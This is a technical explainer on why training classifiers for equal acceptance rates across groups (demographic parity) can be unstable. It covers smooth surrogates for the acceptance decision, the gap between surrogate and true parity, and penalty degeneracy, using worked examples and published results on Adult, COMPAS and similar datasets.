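# Why training a classifier for equal acceptance rates across groups can be unstable

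## What equal acceptance rates require and what counts as unstable training

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as job or loan applicants to accept or reject. It learns its rule from past cases with known outcomes. If those outcomes differed between men and women, or between racial groups, the rule usually reproduces the difference. Deleting the group label from the data rarely helps, because occupation, working hours or postcode carry much of the same information. Researchers in fair machine learning therefore often add a requirement to the training, and one of the earliest was that the classifier accept every group at the same rate.

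Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy framed equal acceptance rates as a learning problem in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), where the goal is an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. They were concerned with training data in which the link between attribute and outcome was unjustified, because the data came from sources with different labelling criteria or from a biased decision process. In their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) wrote that conflicting constraints can be hard to balance, "leading to more difficult or unstable training". They support the remark with one reference, a 2019 paper by Andrew Cotter and colleagues, and offer no measurements of their own. A few paragraphs earlier they use "stable" differently, for methods whose performance holds up when the training data change slightly. These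 two kinds of instability may have different causes.

### How a classifier learns

The classifier computes a real-valued score from a person's features and accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, here zero. Many papers instead use a probability between 0 and 1 with a threshold of one half, which is equivalent after a change of scale.

The training loss measures how badly the scores fit the known outcomes, averaged over the training cases. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), where z is the score and y is +1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one. The loss is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side of the threshold, and it grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the threshold when the score is far on the wrong side.

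Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the model's parameters a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest. On large datasets, each step estimates this direction from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training cases. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines the initial parameters and the order of the minibatches.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. If a loss is convex, any point that no small step can improve is already a lowest point. The logistic loss of a linear score is convex in the parameters, so training such a model from different seeds gives nearly the same answer. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the seed can matter even without a fairness requirement. Adding such a requirement often makes the linear model's loss non-convex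 too. Caton and Haas list this among the main problems of fairness penalties, which are often non-convex or become convex only by losing their probabilistic interpretation.

### Acceptance rates, the gap and the tolerance

Let the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, take two values, a and b. Demographic parity, also known as independence, holds when

P(accept | group a) = P(accept | group b).

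The parity gap, G, is the acceptance rate of group a minus that of group b. The tolerance, ε, is the largest absolute gap the user allows. If ε = 0, the two rates must be equal, and if ε = 0.05, they can differ by up to five percentage points.

The gap depends only on yes-or-no decisions. Caton and Haas state a stronger form of independence, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. A classifier can have a gap of zero without meeting this condition. For example, 30% of each group might score above the threshold of zero, with the accepted members of group a far above it and those of group b barely above it. A small downward shift in the scores would then reject many people in b and hardly anyone in a.

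Published numbers may not be directly comparable, because papers measure departures from parity in different ways. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., 2025) averages the groups' absolute distances from the mean of the group rates. With two groups, this gives half the absolute parity gap.

US hiring law compares selection rates by their ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. No fixed limit on the difference between rates is equivalent to this test. Acceptance rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by 0.05 and fail, while rates of 0.90 and 0.80 differ by 0.10 and pass. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job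 discrimination, plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued the final rule on this change and was targeting November 2026.

Demographic parity ignores real differences in outcomes between the groups, a well-known drawback that Caton and Haas also point out. If a larger share of one group is qualified, a classifier that never errs violates parity. Two other families of criteria take outcomes into account. Separation compares acceptance rates among people with the same true outcome, and sufficiency compares true outcomes among people who received the same prediction. People disagree on legal and ethical grounds about which criterion is right. Whichever is right, the parity requirement and the labels can pull the parameters in different directions during training.

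### Twenty people and two datasets

A small example shows the conflict. Twenty people apply, ten from each group, and they fall into six cells.

| Cell | Group | People | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | a | 4 | yes |
| A2 | a | 3 | yes |
| A3 | a | 3 | no |
| B1 | b | 4 | no |
| B2 | b | 3 | yes |
| B3 | b | 3 | no |

Members of a cell have identical features, so the classifier gives them all the same score and can only accept or reject the cell as a whole. Accepting exactly the qualified means accepting A1, A2 and B2. Group a then has an acceptance rate of 0.7 and group b a rate of 0.3. The classifier makes no errors, and the gap is 0.4. (The ratio of the rates is about 0.43, far below four fifths.)

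Closing the gap completely requires at least four errors, for any choice of cells. Rejecting A1, for example, lowers group a's acceptance rate to 0.3 but turns away four qualified people.

Most experiments in this field use larger datasets, and two recur. One is Adult, an extract of 48,842 people's records from the 1994 US census database. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. Women make up a third of the records. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn that much, so a classifier that made no errors would have a gap in acceptance rates of about 0.19.

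The COMPAS dataset is named after commercial software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica collected the software's scores, along with criminal records, for about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The usual task is to predict whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years, and the usual sensitive attribute is race. "Acceptance" here means a prediction of no new charge. About three fifths of the white defendants and about half of the Black defendants had no new charge. The labels record whom police and prosecutors charged, which is not quite the same as who committed a new offence.

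Both datasets are old and small by current standards. Kliachkin and colleagues instead use Folktables, a Python package that draws prediction tasks from more recent US census data. They also cite a 2023 benchmark by Han and colleagues, which found that some widely used fairness datasets do not consistently show a fairness problem. This matters for stability because a method can hardly show a steady improvement on data where the original gap does not appear consistently.

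### Two ways to write the task

Write θ for the classifier's parameters and L(θ) for its training loss. The constrained form of the task is

minimise L(θ) subject to |G(θ)| ≤ ε.

The penalised form is

minimise L(θ) + λ·R(θ),

where R is a parity term that equals zero when the rates are equal and grows with the gap, such as |G| or G², and λ is the penalty weight. In both forms, gradient-based training needs a surrogate, a smooth function of the score that stands in for the yes-or-no decision.

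In the constrained form, the user sets the largest acceptable gap, and training looks for the best classifier within that limit. In the penalised form, the user sets how much weight to give parity relative to loss, and learns the resulting gap only after training. Cotter and colleagues, as cited by Kliachkin and colleagues, prefer hard constraints for this reason. A suitable penalty weight may change from one dataset to the next, whereas a limit on the gap means the same thing everywhere, and a user with several goals can write one constraint for each. They acknowledge that the constrained problem is harder to solve.

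The constraint |G| ≤ ε is part of the difficulty because it combines two conditions, G ≤ ε and −G ≤ ε, whose corrections act in opposite directions. When group a's rate is too high, the correction lowers it relative to group b's. If a step goes so far that group b's rate becomes too high, the correction changes sign. A smaller tolerance ε narrows the range of G in which neither correction applies.

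Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed recent algorithms for constrained training and found none with a convergence guarantee for the general case that covers neural networks. In that case, the loss and the constraint are both non-convex, have kinks, and are estimated from random samples of the data. Only three of the algorithms that allow a randomly sampled constraint could handle an inequality such as the one above. The paper's experiments limit the difference between the groups' losses, because a loss changes continuously with the parameters, whereas an acceptance rate stays constant until somebody's score crosses the threshold and then jumps. The missing guarantee is therefore, if anything, more serious for demographic parity than for the constraints in their benchmark. But it is not evidence that training fails in practice, which only experiments can settle.

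### Four things that "unstable" can mean

Training is unstable with respect to the seed if two runs with the same model, data and settings, but different seeds, produce noticeably different classifiers. Averages can hide this. Both classifiers might accept 30% of each group and make equally many errors, yet accept different people, so some applicants' decisions depend on the seed. The flip count measures this instability as the number of test cases on which two runs of the same method decide differently.

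A method can also give the same answer for every seed but a different one after a slight change in the data, such as removing ten people from the training set or splitting the data differently into training and test parts. Caton and Haas mean this kind of instability when they write that many fair methods are not stable, a claim they base on experiments from 2019 with repeated splits. Some of this variation is unavoidable in any estimate from a finite sample, and it is larger when one group is small.

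Training can also be unstable within a single run. The gap in acceptance rates rises above the tolerance, the correction reduces it, minimizing the loss widens it again, and the run never settles. The final classifier then depends on the step at which training happened to stop. Caton and Haas's remark about conflicting constraints fits this behaviour best, although they do not say what they mean by unstable training.

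Finally, the result may jump when the user changes λ or ε slightly. In the example of the twenty people, the classifier without errors is allowed at ε = 0.40. At ε = 0.39 it is not, and the best remaining choice makes three errors. An exact search through all the combinations of cells would find the same jump, so the optimisation did not cause it. With only six cells, the acceptance rates cannot change gradually, so the best solution changes abruptly. In other cases the training procedure causes the jump, and a better optimiser could remove it.

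These problems overlap in practice. When a run keeps crossing the limit, a new seed changes where in the cycle it stops, so results differ between seeds. But a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. For example, averaging the last few hundred steps can reduce oscillation within a run, but it adds no data for a small group. Neural networks also vary from seed to seed without any parity term, so only the variation beyond what the same model shows when trained on the loss alone can be attributed to the parity requirement.

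## Replacing the acceptance decision with a smooth function

Gradient descent can't reduce the parity gap directly, because an acceptance rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Suppose the seven accepted members of group a in the twenty-person example all score 2. Moving those scores by 0.001 leaves the rate at 0.7, so its derivative is zero. A penalty such as λG² therefore adds nothing to the gradient, and training runs as it would without the penalty.

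A surrogate φ(z) therefore takes the place of the decision, which is 1 for a score z above zero and 0 otherwise. Training then works with

G_φ = (mean of φ(z) in group a) − (mean of φ(z) in group b)

in place of the true gap G.

### The candidates

The linear surrogate, φ(z) = z, drops the threshold and compares the groups' mean scores. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a limit on the covariance between group membership and score. With membership coded as 0 or 1, the covariance equals the difference in mean scores multiplied by N_a·N_b/N², where N_a and N_b are the group sizes and N = N_a + N_b. On the Adult dataset this factor is about 0.22, so a covariance limit of 0.01 lets the mean scores differ by up to about 0.045. This difference is in units of score and does not correspond to any particular difference in acceptance rates.

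Replacing the acceptance decision with the classifier's score is attractive because it can keep the training problem convex. If the score is linear in the classifier's parameters, so is the difference in mean scores between groups, and limiting that difference from above and below preserves convexity. The random seed then hardly affects the result.

The ReLU max(0, z), the hinge max(0, z + 1), and the log-sigmoid log(1 + e^z) come closer to the step at low scores, where they are flat or nearly flat, but they grow without limit at high scores. Each is convex, but G_φ subtracts one group's mean from the other's, and a difference of convex functions is generally not convex.

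The sigmoid of the score z, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying the score by a steepness c gives 1/(1 + e^(−cz)), which approaches the step function as c grows. These bounded surrogates are not convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

### The surrogate gap

Write d(z) for the decision, 1 or 0. Subtracting G_φ from G gives

G − G_φ = (mean of d(z) − φ(z) in group a) − (mean of d(z) − φ(z) in group b).

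The surrogate gap is G − G_φ, where G is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates and G_φ is its smooth approximation. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) centres its analysis on this gap. An approximation error that is the same on average in both groups cancels out, so only the difference between the groups' errors remains. By the triangle inequality, |G| ≤ |G_φ| + |G − G_φ|. Training reduces |G_φ| but does not control |G − G_φ|.

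An example with eight people shows the effect. Group a has scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group b has −1, −1, −1 and 3. The classifier accepts three of the four people in a and one of the four in b, so the true gap in acceptance rates is 0.5. In the last column of the table, the accepted member of b scores 5 instead of 3, which doesn't change any decision.

| Surrogate | φ(z) | Range | G_φ | G_φ with 5 in place of 3 |
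|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | unlimited | 0 | −0.50 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 upwards | 0 | −0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^z) | 0 upwards | 0 | −0.49 |
| Hinge | max(0, z + 1) | 0 upwards | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 5 | 1/(1 + e^(−5z)) | 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| True decision | 1 if z > 0, else 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The hinge gives the right value at first, but this is a coincidence, because moving one score changes it to zero. The linear surrogate, the ReLU and the log-sigmoid give zero at first and have the wrong sign after the move. Penalizing their square would then raise group a's scores relative to group b's, which would tend to widen the true gap. The ordinary sigmoid barely changes after the move, but its value is far too small because it counts an acceptance at score 1 as 0.73 of an acceptance.

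Raising the steepness from 1 to 5 corrects most of that error, but it also shrinks the gradient at a score of 1 from 0.197 to 0.033 and raises it at the threshold from 0.25 to 1.25. The parity correction therefore acts mainly on the few people whose scores are near the threshold at that step.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for another bounded surrogate, tanh(c·max(0, z)). A larger c fits the step better but worsens the gradients. The function is also flat below zero, so the parity gradient comes only from people the classifier currently accepts.

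### A bounded surrogate can be zero while the gap is 0.4

Error can also arise without extreme scores. In the earlier example of twenty people, suppose the sigmoid of a cell's score is its probability of acceptance. We then minimise the logistic loss while requiring the mean probability to be equal in both groups.

Lowering the probability of A3, the unqualified members of group a, reduces both the loss and group a's mean, so it goes to 0. For the mirror-image reason, the probability of B2, the qualified members of group b, goes to 1. The other fourteen people have to absorb the rest of the difference. The loss treats them alike, so the seven qualified members of a get a probability p and the seven unqualified members of b get 1 − p. Equal means require

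7p = 3 + 7(1 − p),

which gives p = 5/7. Cells A1 and A2 end up at 5/7, cells B1 and B3 at 2/7, and both groups have a mean of exactly one half.

The classifier still accepts exactly the qualified people, because a probability of 5/7 corresponds to a score of 0.92, which is above the threshold, and 2/7 corresponds to −0.92, which is below it. The true gap in acceptance rates is therefore still 0.4, although the surrogate is zero.

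This can still happen with a steeper sigmoid in the parity term. If the steepness is 5, dividing the scores of those four cells by 5 satisfies the condition again without changing any decisions. Fourteen of the twenty people then have scores within 0.19 of the threshold, so a small difference between two runs could reverse many of the decisions about them.

### What the linear constraint leaves free

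Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined the surrogates in use at the time and found that a classifier could satisfy the relaxed constraint and still have a large gap. One of their objections is that the linear constraint ignores the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every score. The intercept raises both group means equally, so it cancels out of the constraint, but it can still change the gap in acceptance rates. In the eight-person example, adding 2 to every score changes the true gap from 0.5 to −0.25, and adding 4 makes it zero because the classifier then accepts everyone. The linear value is zero in all three cases. The constraint therefore doesn't directly restrict the intercept, and the predictive loss sets it.

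*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a small dataset on which the linear value is 0 but the true gap is 0.25, and another on which the linear value is 0.5 but the true gap is 0. In the second case, the constraint rules out a classifier that meets demographic parity.

Flexible models make this problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues compared linear classifiers with ones based on a radial basis function kernel, which score people by their similarity to stored training cases and can draw curved boundaries. A kernel model can satisfy the linear constraint by greatly changing a few people's scores, with little loss of accuracy. This makes the groups' mean scores equal but leaves nearly all decisions unchanged.

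They set the tolerance to zero and repeated each run ten times. The table gives average absolute values on test data for the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. Besides Adult, the datasets are a 2001 Dutch census extract, attribute labels for celebrity photographs (CelebA), and crime statistics for US communities.

| Dataset | Model | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint | Linear value with constraint |
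|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult | kernel | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dutch census | linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dutch census | kernel | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | linear | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | kernel | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Communities | linear | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Communities | kernel | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

On Adult with the kernel, the constraint cut the linear value from 0.52 to 0.02 but the true gap by only 0.01. The linear model's perfect result on the same data is less impressive than it looks, because its error rate of 0.24 equals that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, and such a classifier always has no gap. The CelebA results show that using a simple model does not guarantee a small true gap.

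Lohaus and colleagues also varied the size regulariser, a term with weight β that penalises large model parameters. On a sample of 1,000 people from Adult, changing the tolerance affected the kernel model's gap only when β was large enough to keep the model simple. A user who tightens the tolerance may therefore see no change in the gap, then see a large one after adjusting β, which has no obvious connection with parity.

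One objection to these experiments is that the researchers chose β and the kernel width for accuracy alone, which favours complex models. When they instead chose settings partly for the measured gap, the linear constraints did about as well as the better methods on most datasets, though not for the linear model on CelebA. But then it is unclear how much of the result is due to the constraint and how much to the selection of settings.

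Most of these failures are consistent from run to run. The kernel model's gap on Adult was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so repeating the training would not have revealed the problem. But on COMPAS, the standard deviation of the kernel model's gap rose from 0.02 without a constraint to 0.03 with the covariance constraint and 0.05 with a close variant of it. The linear value on test data averaged 0.24 and 0.29 for the two constraints, although it was constrained to zero in training. Lohaus and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be consistent with a constraint that depends on a few unusual scores in the training sample.

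### Bounding the gap from both sides

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep convexity and still guarantee the true gap. (Later papers often cite this work as Wu and colleagues, after the first author of the conference version.) They start from an equivalent way of writing the gap,

G = (share of a accepted) + (share of b rejected) − 1,

and replace the decisions differently for each of the two conditions in |G| ≤ ε. For G ≤ ε they use a convex function that lies above the step, such as κ(z) = max(0, z + 1). For −G ≤ ε they use a concave function that lies below it, such as δ(z) = min(z, 1). Rejections get the same functions with the sign of the score reversed. The result is an upper bound G_κ and a lower bound G_δ on the true gap, and limiting the one from above and the other from below gives a convex problem.

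The bounds are too far apart. The difference κ(z) − δ(z) equals 1 for scores between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. Each group therefore adds at least 1 to the difference between G_κ and G_δ, so they always differ by at least 2. No classifier on any dataset can then satisfy both G_κ ≤ ε and G_δ ≥ −ε unless ε is at least 1.

Zhang and colleagues adjust these limits by constants that depend on the data and the chosen surrogate. Lohaus and colleagues tested the adjusted version on a toy dataset of 600 points and found that it had no solution for any equal pair of tolerances up to 1.13. The gap can never exceed 1, so equal tolerances large enough to make the problem solvable on this dataset do not restrict the gap.

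Zhang and colleagues reached smaller gaps than the covariance methods on Adult and the Dutch census data. They obtained different gaps by adjusting the two limits. This is a reasonable way to use the convex bounds, but the smaller gaps were not due to the guarantee.

### Cases far from the threshold

An unbounded surrogate gives most weight to the people with the most extreme scores. To see how common such people are, Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on three datasets, with and without the linear constraint, and drew box plots of people's distances from the decision boundary. Outliers in these plots made up 7.61% of the points for Adult, 5.12% for COMPAS and 0.82% for Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. Nearly all the outliers were on the accepted side, so a small number of accepted people can strongly affect their group's mean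 score.

Yao and colleagues recommend the sigmoid with adjustable steepness. They argue that it should be more stable because a surrogate between 0 and 1 keeps G_φ between −1 and 1, so the variance of G_φ cannot exceed 1. This bound is correct but too weak to explain much, because the standard deviations at issue are a few hundredths.

The experiments are more informative. They trained a linear classifier with each surrogate as a penalty and measured the absolute gap on test data. The paper's appendix gives these means and standard deviations:

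| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity term | 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.281 ± 0.035 |
| Linear | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.037 ± 0.041 | 0.039 ± 0.022 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 ± 0.025 | 0.043 ± 0.038 | 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Hinge | 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.035 ± 0.037 | 0.033 ± 0.021 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 ± 0.011 | 0.021 ± 0.044 | 0.034 ± 0.013 |
| Sigmoid, chosen steepness | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.014 ± 0.031 | 0.030 ± 0.018 |

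On Adult, a bounded surrogate roughly halves both the remaining gap and its spread. The ordinary sigmoid achieves almost all of that reduction, and a steeper one adds little. On COMPAS, the ordinary sigmoid has a smaller spread than the steeper one. The comparison also somewhat favours the steeper sigmoid, because Yao and colleagues chose its steepness from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to the gap on validation data, while the other surrogates had no extra setting to tune.

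The most striking case is Bank Marketing, where the gap hardly varied between runs without a parity term. Every parity term reduced the average gap but made its spread between runs at least ten times larger. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so a mean of 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.031 implies many runs near zero and a few with a much larger gap. A single training run could produce either result. The gap probably varies this much partly because the smaller group makes up only about a twentieth of the dataset.

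In the same paper, Yao and colleagues try to remove the surrogate gap during training. They multiply group b's surrogate by a factor chosen so that G_φ equals G for the current classifier, then retrain and recompute the factor until it settles. They smooth successive factors to avoid oscillation and abandon the correction if the factor becomes negative. For the linear surrogate on Adult, the gap fell from 0.060 to 0.053 and its standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.010. For the steeper sigmoid, the gap rose from 0.029 to 0.037. The correction seems worth using only where the original surrogate was poor.

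### What a small surrogate value guarantees

A bounded surrogate does allow a guarantee, provided that nobody is too close to the threshold. Suppose φ is at least 1 − γ for everyone accepted and at most γ for everyone rejected, with γ below one half. Let r_a and r_b be the acceptance rates. The mean of φ in group a is then at least (1 − γ)r_a, and in group b it is at most r_b + γ(1 − r_b). Subtracting gives

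G_φ ≥ (1 − γ)G − γ.

The same argument holds with the groups exchanged. If |G_φ| ≤ ε, it follows that

|G| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

Yao and colleagues give a stronger bound, ε/2 + γ, but it cannot hold for a surrogate between 0 and 1. If every score is far from the threshold, γ is close to zero and the surrogate nearly equals the decision. A true gap of 0.10 then gives a surrogate value of 0.10, but their bound would limit the gap to about 0.05. Their proof assumes that φ(−z) = −φ(z). The sigmoid does not have this property, but a function running from −1 to 1 can, and it produces values of G_φ twice as large.

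*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) adapts the theorem to surrogates between 0 and 1 and obtains a bound of ε + γ. This is still slightly too strong, because one step of the proof places 2φ − 1 between 1 − γ and 1 for accepted people, while the assumptions only put it between 1 − 2γ and 1. Correcting that step gives ε + 2γ.

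In the example with twenty people, ε = 0 and γ = 2/7, so both printed bounds come to about 0.29. The true gap is 0.4, so both bounds fail. The direct bound is (2/7)/(5/7) = 0.4, which equals the true gap, so no smaller bound can hold under these assumptions.

The steeper the sigmoid, the closer scores can be to the threshold without violating the assumption. For γ = 0.01, the product of steepness and distance from the threshold must be at least 4.6. With an ordinary sigmoid of steepness 1, every score must be at least 4.6 away from zero, which is unrealistic for most datasets. The required distance falls to 0.92 at steepness 5 and 0.09 at steepness 50. If every score meets the requirement, a tolerance of 0.05 on the surrogate limits the true gap to about 0.061.

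Yao and colleagues also extend the theorem to the case where k people violate the assumption, adding a term that grows with k. They argue that dealing with people far from the threshold keeps k small, but those people meet the assumption automatically. The people who violate it are near the threshold, and once the surrogate is bounded, they determine how far the true gap can be from the surrogate value.

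### The smoothed step

Khatti and colleagues build their surrogate from a ramp that is 0 below −½, rises in a straight line, and is 1 above ½. To round off its two corners, they replace max(t, 0) with

½(t + √(t² + μ)),

where a small μ gives sharper corners. They apply this once at the lower corner and once at the upper one. A scale factor α multiplies the score beforehand and plays the same part as the steepness of a sigmoid. The ramp is already close to 0 or 1 a short way from the threshold, where an ordinary sigmoid is not. Its slope also dies away more slowly at a distance, roughly with the square of the distance instead of exponentially, so people far from the threshold keep a small gradient.

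They impose the surrogate as a hard constraint, and their experiments limit the ratio of the two acceptance rates, as the four-fifths rule does, rather than the difference. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset and a linear model on a Law School dataset in which race was the sensitive attribute. Without scaling, the smoothed step almost reached the required ratio, and the sigmoid missed it by a wide margin. With α = 50, both surrogates matched it closely. These results are for the training data, and the paper reports similar ones for test data.

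Enforcing the required ratio reduced accuracy moderately. On Adult, the classifier reached 81.4% accuracy at a ratio of 0.8 and 80.8% at 0.9, compared with 75.6% for rejecting everyone. Law School is a weaker test because accepting everyone would satisfy any ratio and give 89.1% accuracy, close to the classifier's 90.1% at a ratio of 0.8.

Researchers disagree on whether such a steep surrogate makes training harder. A sigmoid with steepness 50 has a slope of 12.5 at the threshold but only 0.002 at a distance of 0.2 from it. Yao and colleagues warn that excessive steepness weakens the gradient, and Padh and colleagues agree. Khatti and colleagues found no such difficulty. In their main runs, they computed each gradient from the whole training set, which removes minibatch noise, and used an algorithm that treats the constraint explicitly at each step. They obtained similar results with minibatches,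 for which they recommend drawing a fixed number of people from each group. This keeps the estimated gradient of the parity term correct on average.

The method is slow on Adult, the larger problem, where an average run on a laptop processor took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues do not report how much their results varied across random seeds. The results are good evidence that a steep bounded surrogate can keep acceptance rates where the user wants them, but they do not show whether two runs would accept the same people. When the smoothed step was used as a penalty instead of a constraint, the measured unfairness on Law School did not always fall as the penalty grew heavier.

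## Setting the penalty weight and the tolerance

The penalty weight λ and the tolerance ε are both used to trade a little accuracy for a smaller gap in acceptance rates. With an unbounded surrogate, this trade-off can break down once λ passes a certain value. Tightening ε can also reverse a decision and then, as ε gets tighter still, restore it, even when an exact search finds the best classifier at each setting.

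### When the parity term outweighs the loss

Suppose group a has the higher acceptance rate. Of the two conditions in |G| ≤ ε, only G ≤ ε then restricts the classifier, so some methods minimise

L(θ) + λ·G_φ(θ),

where G_φ keeps its sign, because training may have to push it below zero before G is small enough. The trouble is that a linear surrogate has no lowest value. If G_φ can fall faster than λ-weighted parity costs in L, the objective falls without limit and the optimiser ignores the predictive loss. This is degeneracy. Penalising |G_φ| or G_φ² would prevent it, because neither can be negative, but would also pull the surrogate towards zero whether or not the true gap is small there.

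In 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, worked out when degeneracy occurs. Their theorem covers the logistic loss and any classifier whose score is a weighted sum of features. The features can be the inputs of a linear model or the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. Take a feature that is never negative, with weight w, and write

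- μ_a and μ_b for its mean in each group;
- q for its sum over the qualified people, divided by the number of people in the whole dataset, and u for the same quantity over the unqualified;
- s₋ and s₊ for the slope of the surrogate φ far below and far above the threshold.

For demographic parity, the theorem states:

- If μ_a > μ_b and s₋ > 0, the objective falls without limit as w → −∞ whenever λ > q / (s₋(μ_a − μ_b)).
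- If μ_b > μ_a and s₊ > 0, it falls without limit as w → +∞ whenever λ > u / (s₊(μ_b − μ_a)).

The lowest of these values over all features is the critical weight, λ*.

For the linear surrogate, where both slopes are 1, the first part follows from comparing two growth rates. Lower w by a large amount t. Someone with feature value x then loses xt in score. If that person is qualified, their logistic loss grows by about xt, and if not, it shrinks towards zero. The average loss therefore rises at a rate of q per unit of t. Meanwhile the mean score falls by μ_a·t in group a and by μ_b·t in group b, which lowers G_φ at a rate of μ_a − μ_b. The objective changes at the rate

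q − λ(μ_a − μ_b),

which is negative once λ exceeds q/(μ_a − μ_b). Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Supplement*, prove the general case in the same way, from the limit of the derivative with respect to w. They also extend it to features that take negative values.

Even when fixed features and a linear surrogate make the objective convex, it has no stationary point above λ*. The theorem covers changes to only one weight at a time, so training may become unstable at a smaller λ when several weights change together.

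### Forty people out of a thousand

In an example with 500 people in each group, 40 people in group a and nobody in group b have a certain yes-or-no feature. Ten of the 40 are qualified. As the weight on this feature falls, the average loss rises at a rate of 10/1000 = 0.01, and the difference in mean scores falls at a rate of 40/500 = 0.08. The critical penalty weight is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125.

At λ = 0.15, lowering w to −1,000 raises the average loss by about 10 and reduces the parity term by 12. The objective therefore improves by about 2, even though the average loss is now far above the 0.69 of a classifier that scores everyone zero. Rejecting all 40 people can change the true gap in acceptance rates by at most 0.08, and once their scores are below the threshold, lowering them further changes no decision.

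The gain can be smaller still. If the 40 people are alike in every other respect, w sets their common score freely. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives them a probability of

p = 0.25 − 2λ.

Without a penalty, p is 0.25, the share of these 40 people who are qualified, and the classifier already rejects all of them. The penalty can't reduce the gap any further through this feature, but it still lowers their scores. At λ = 0.125, p reaches zero, which would require an infinitely negative score.

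Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, derive the same limit for a classifier of unrestricted form. At each point in the feature space, the best probability is the true chance of being qualified minus λ times an adjustment. The adjustment is the chance that a person there belongs to group a, minus group a's share of the population. A minimum exists only if the best probability stays between 0 and 1. Their λ multiplies the covariance, so with equal groups the limit of 0.125 becomes 0.5 on their scale. They conclude that any limit on λ must depend on the data, because the safe range shrinks to nothing if some people in the over-represented group have almost no chance of being qualified.

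The simulation had a threshold of 1.18 on that scale. The excess risk, which combines errors and disparity, stayed small below the threshold and rose steeply above it. The risk was lowest at λ = 0.6, the reference value for the comparison, so some rise on either side was to be expected. The simulation also restricted the features to a finite box, because with unbounded features the threshold would have been zero.

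Adding a size regulariser βw² restores a minimum, but that minimum may be useless. In the example with λ = 0.15, a β of about one millionth stops w near −1,050, where the average loss is still above 10. A larger β would stop w closer to zero. The effect of λ then depends on β, which users normally choose for accuracy.

Flexible models are more prone to this instability. If a feature picks out only unqualified members of group a, then q = 0 and the critical weight is zero. In the example of the twenty people, a separate weight for cell A3 has this effect, so any positive λ makes the objective fall without limit. A neural network learns its own features, so training can create such a feature even if the input data contain none.

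### What happened in experiments

Bendekgey and Sudderth first trained logistic regression on a small artificial dataset, where the unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 0.89 and a gap of 0.33. A linear penalty and one of their own surrogates, the log-sigmoid sum, each reduced the gap to 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.74. They then added one qualified member of group b at (1000, 1000), far outside the rest of the data. At the same gap of 0.03, the linear method's accuracy fell to 0.53, while the log-sigmoid sum and the unconstrained model did not change. By the theorem, the linear method is affected because the outlier greatly increases μ_b, which lowers the critical weight, and because raising a qualified person's score does not increase the predictive loss. The same outlier did no harm when it was in group a.

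On Adult, the critical weight was about 0.066 and came from an indicator for working in protective services. Only 4% of the records have this feature, so the failure barely affected accuracy, but it made the log-likelihood (the logistic loss with its sign reversed) much worse. A user who monitored only accuracy and the parity gap could easily have missed the failure. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, but it closely predicted the λ at which training broke down.

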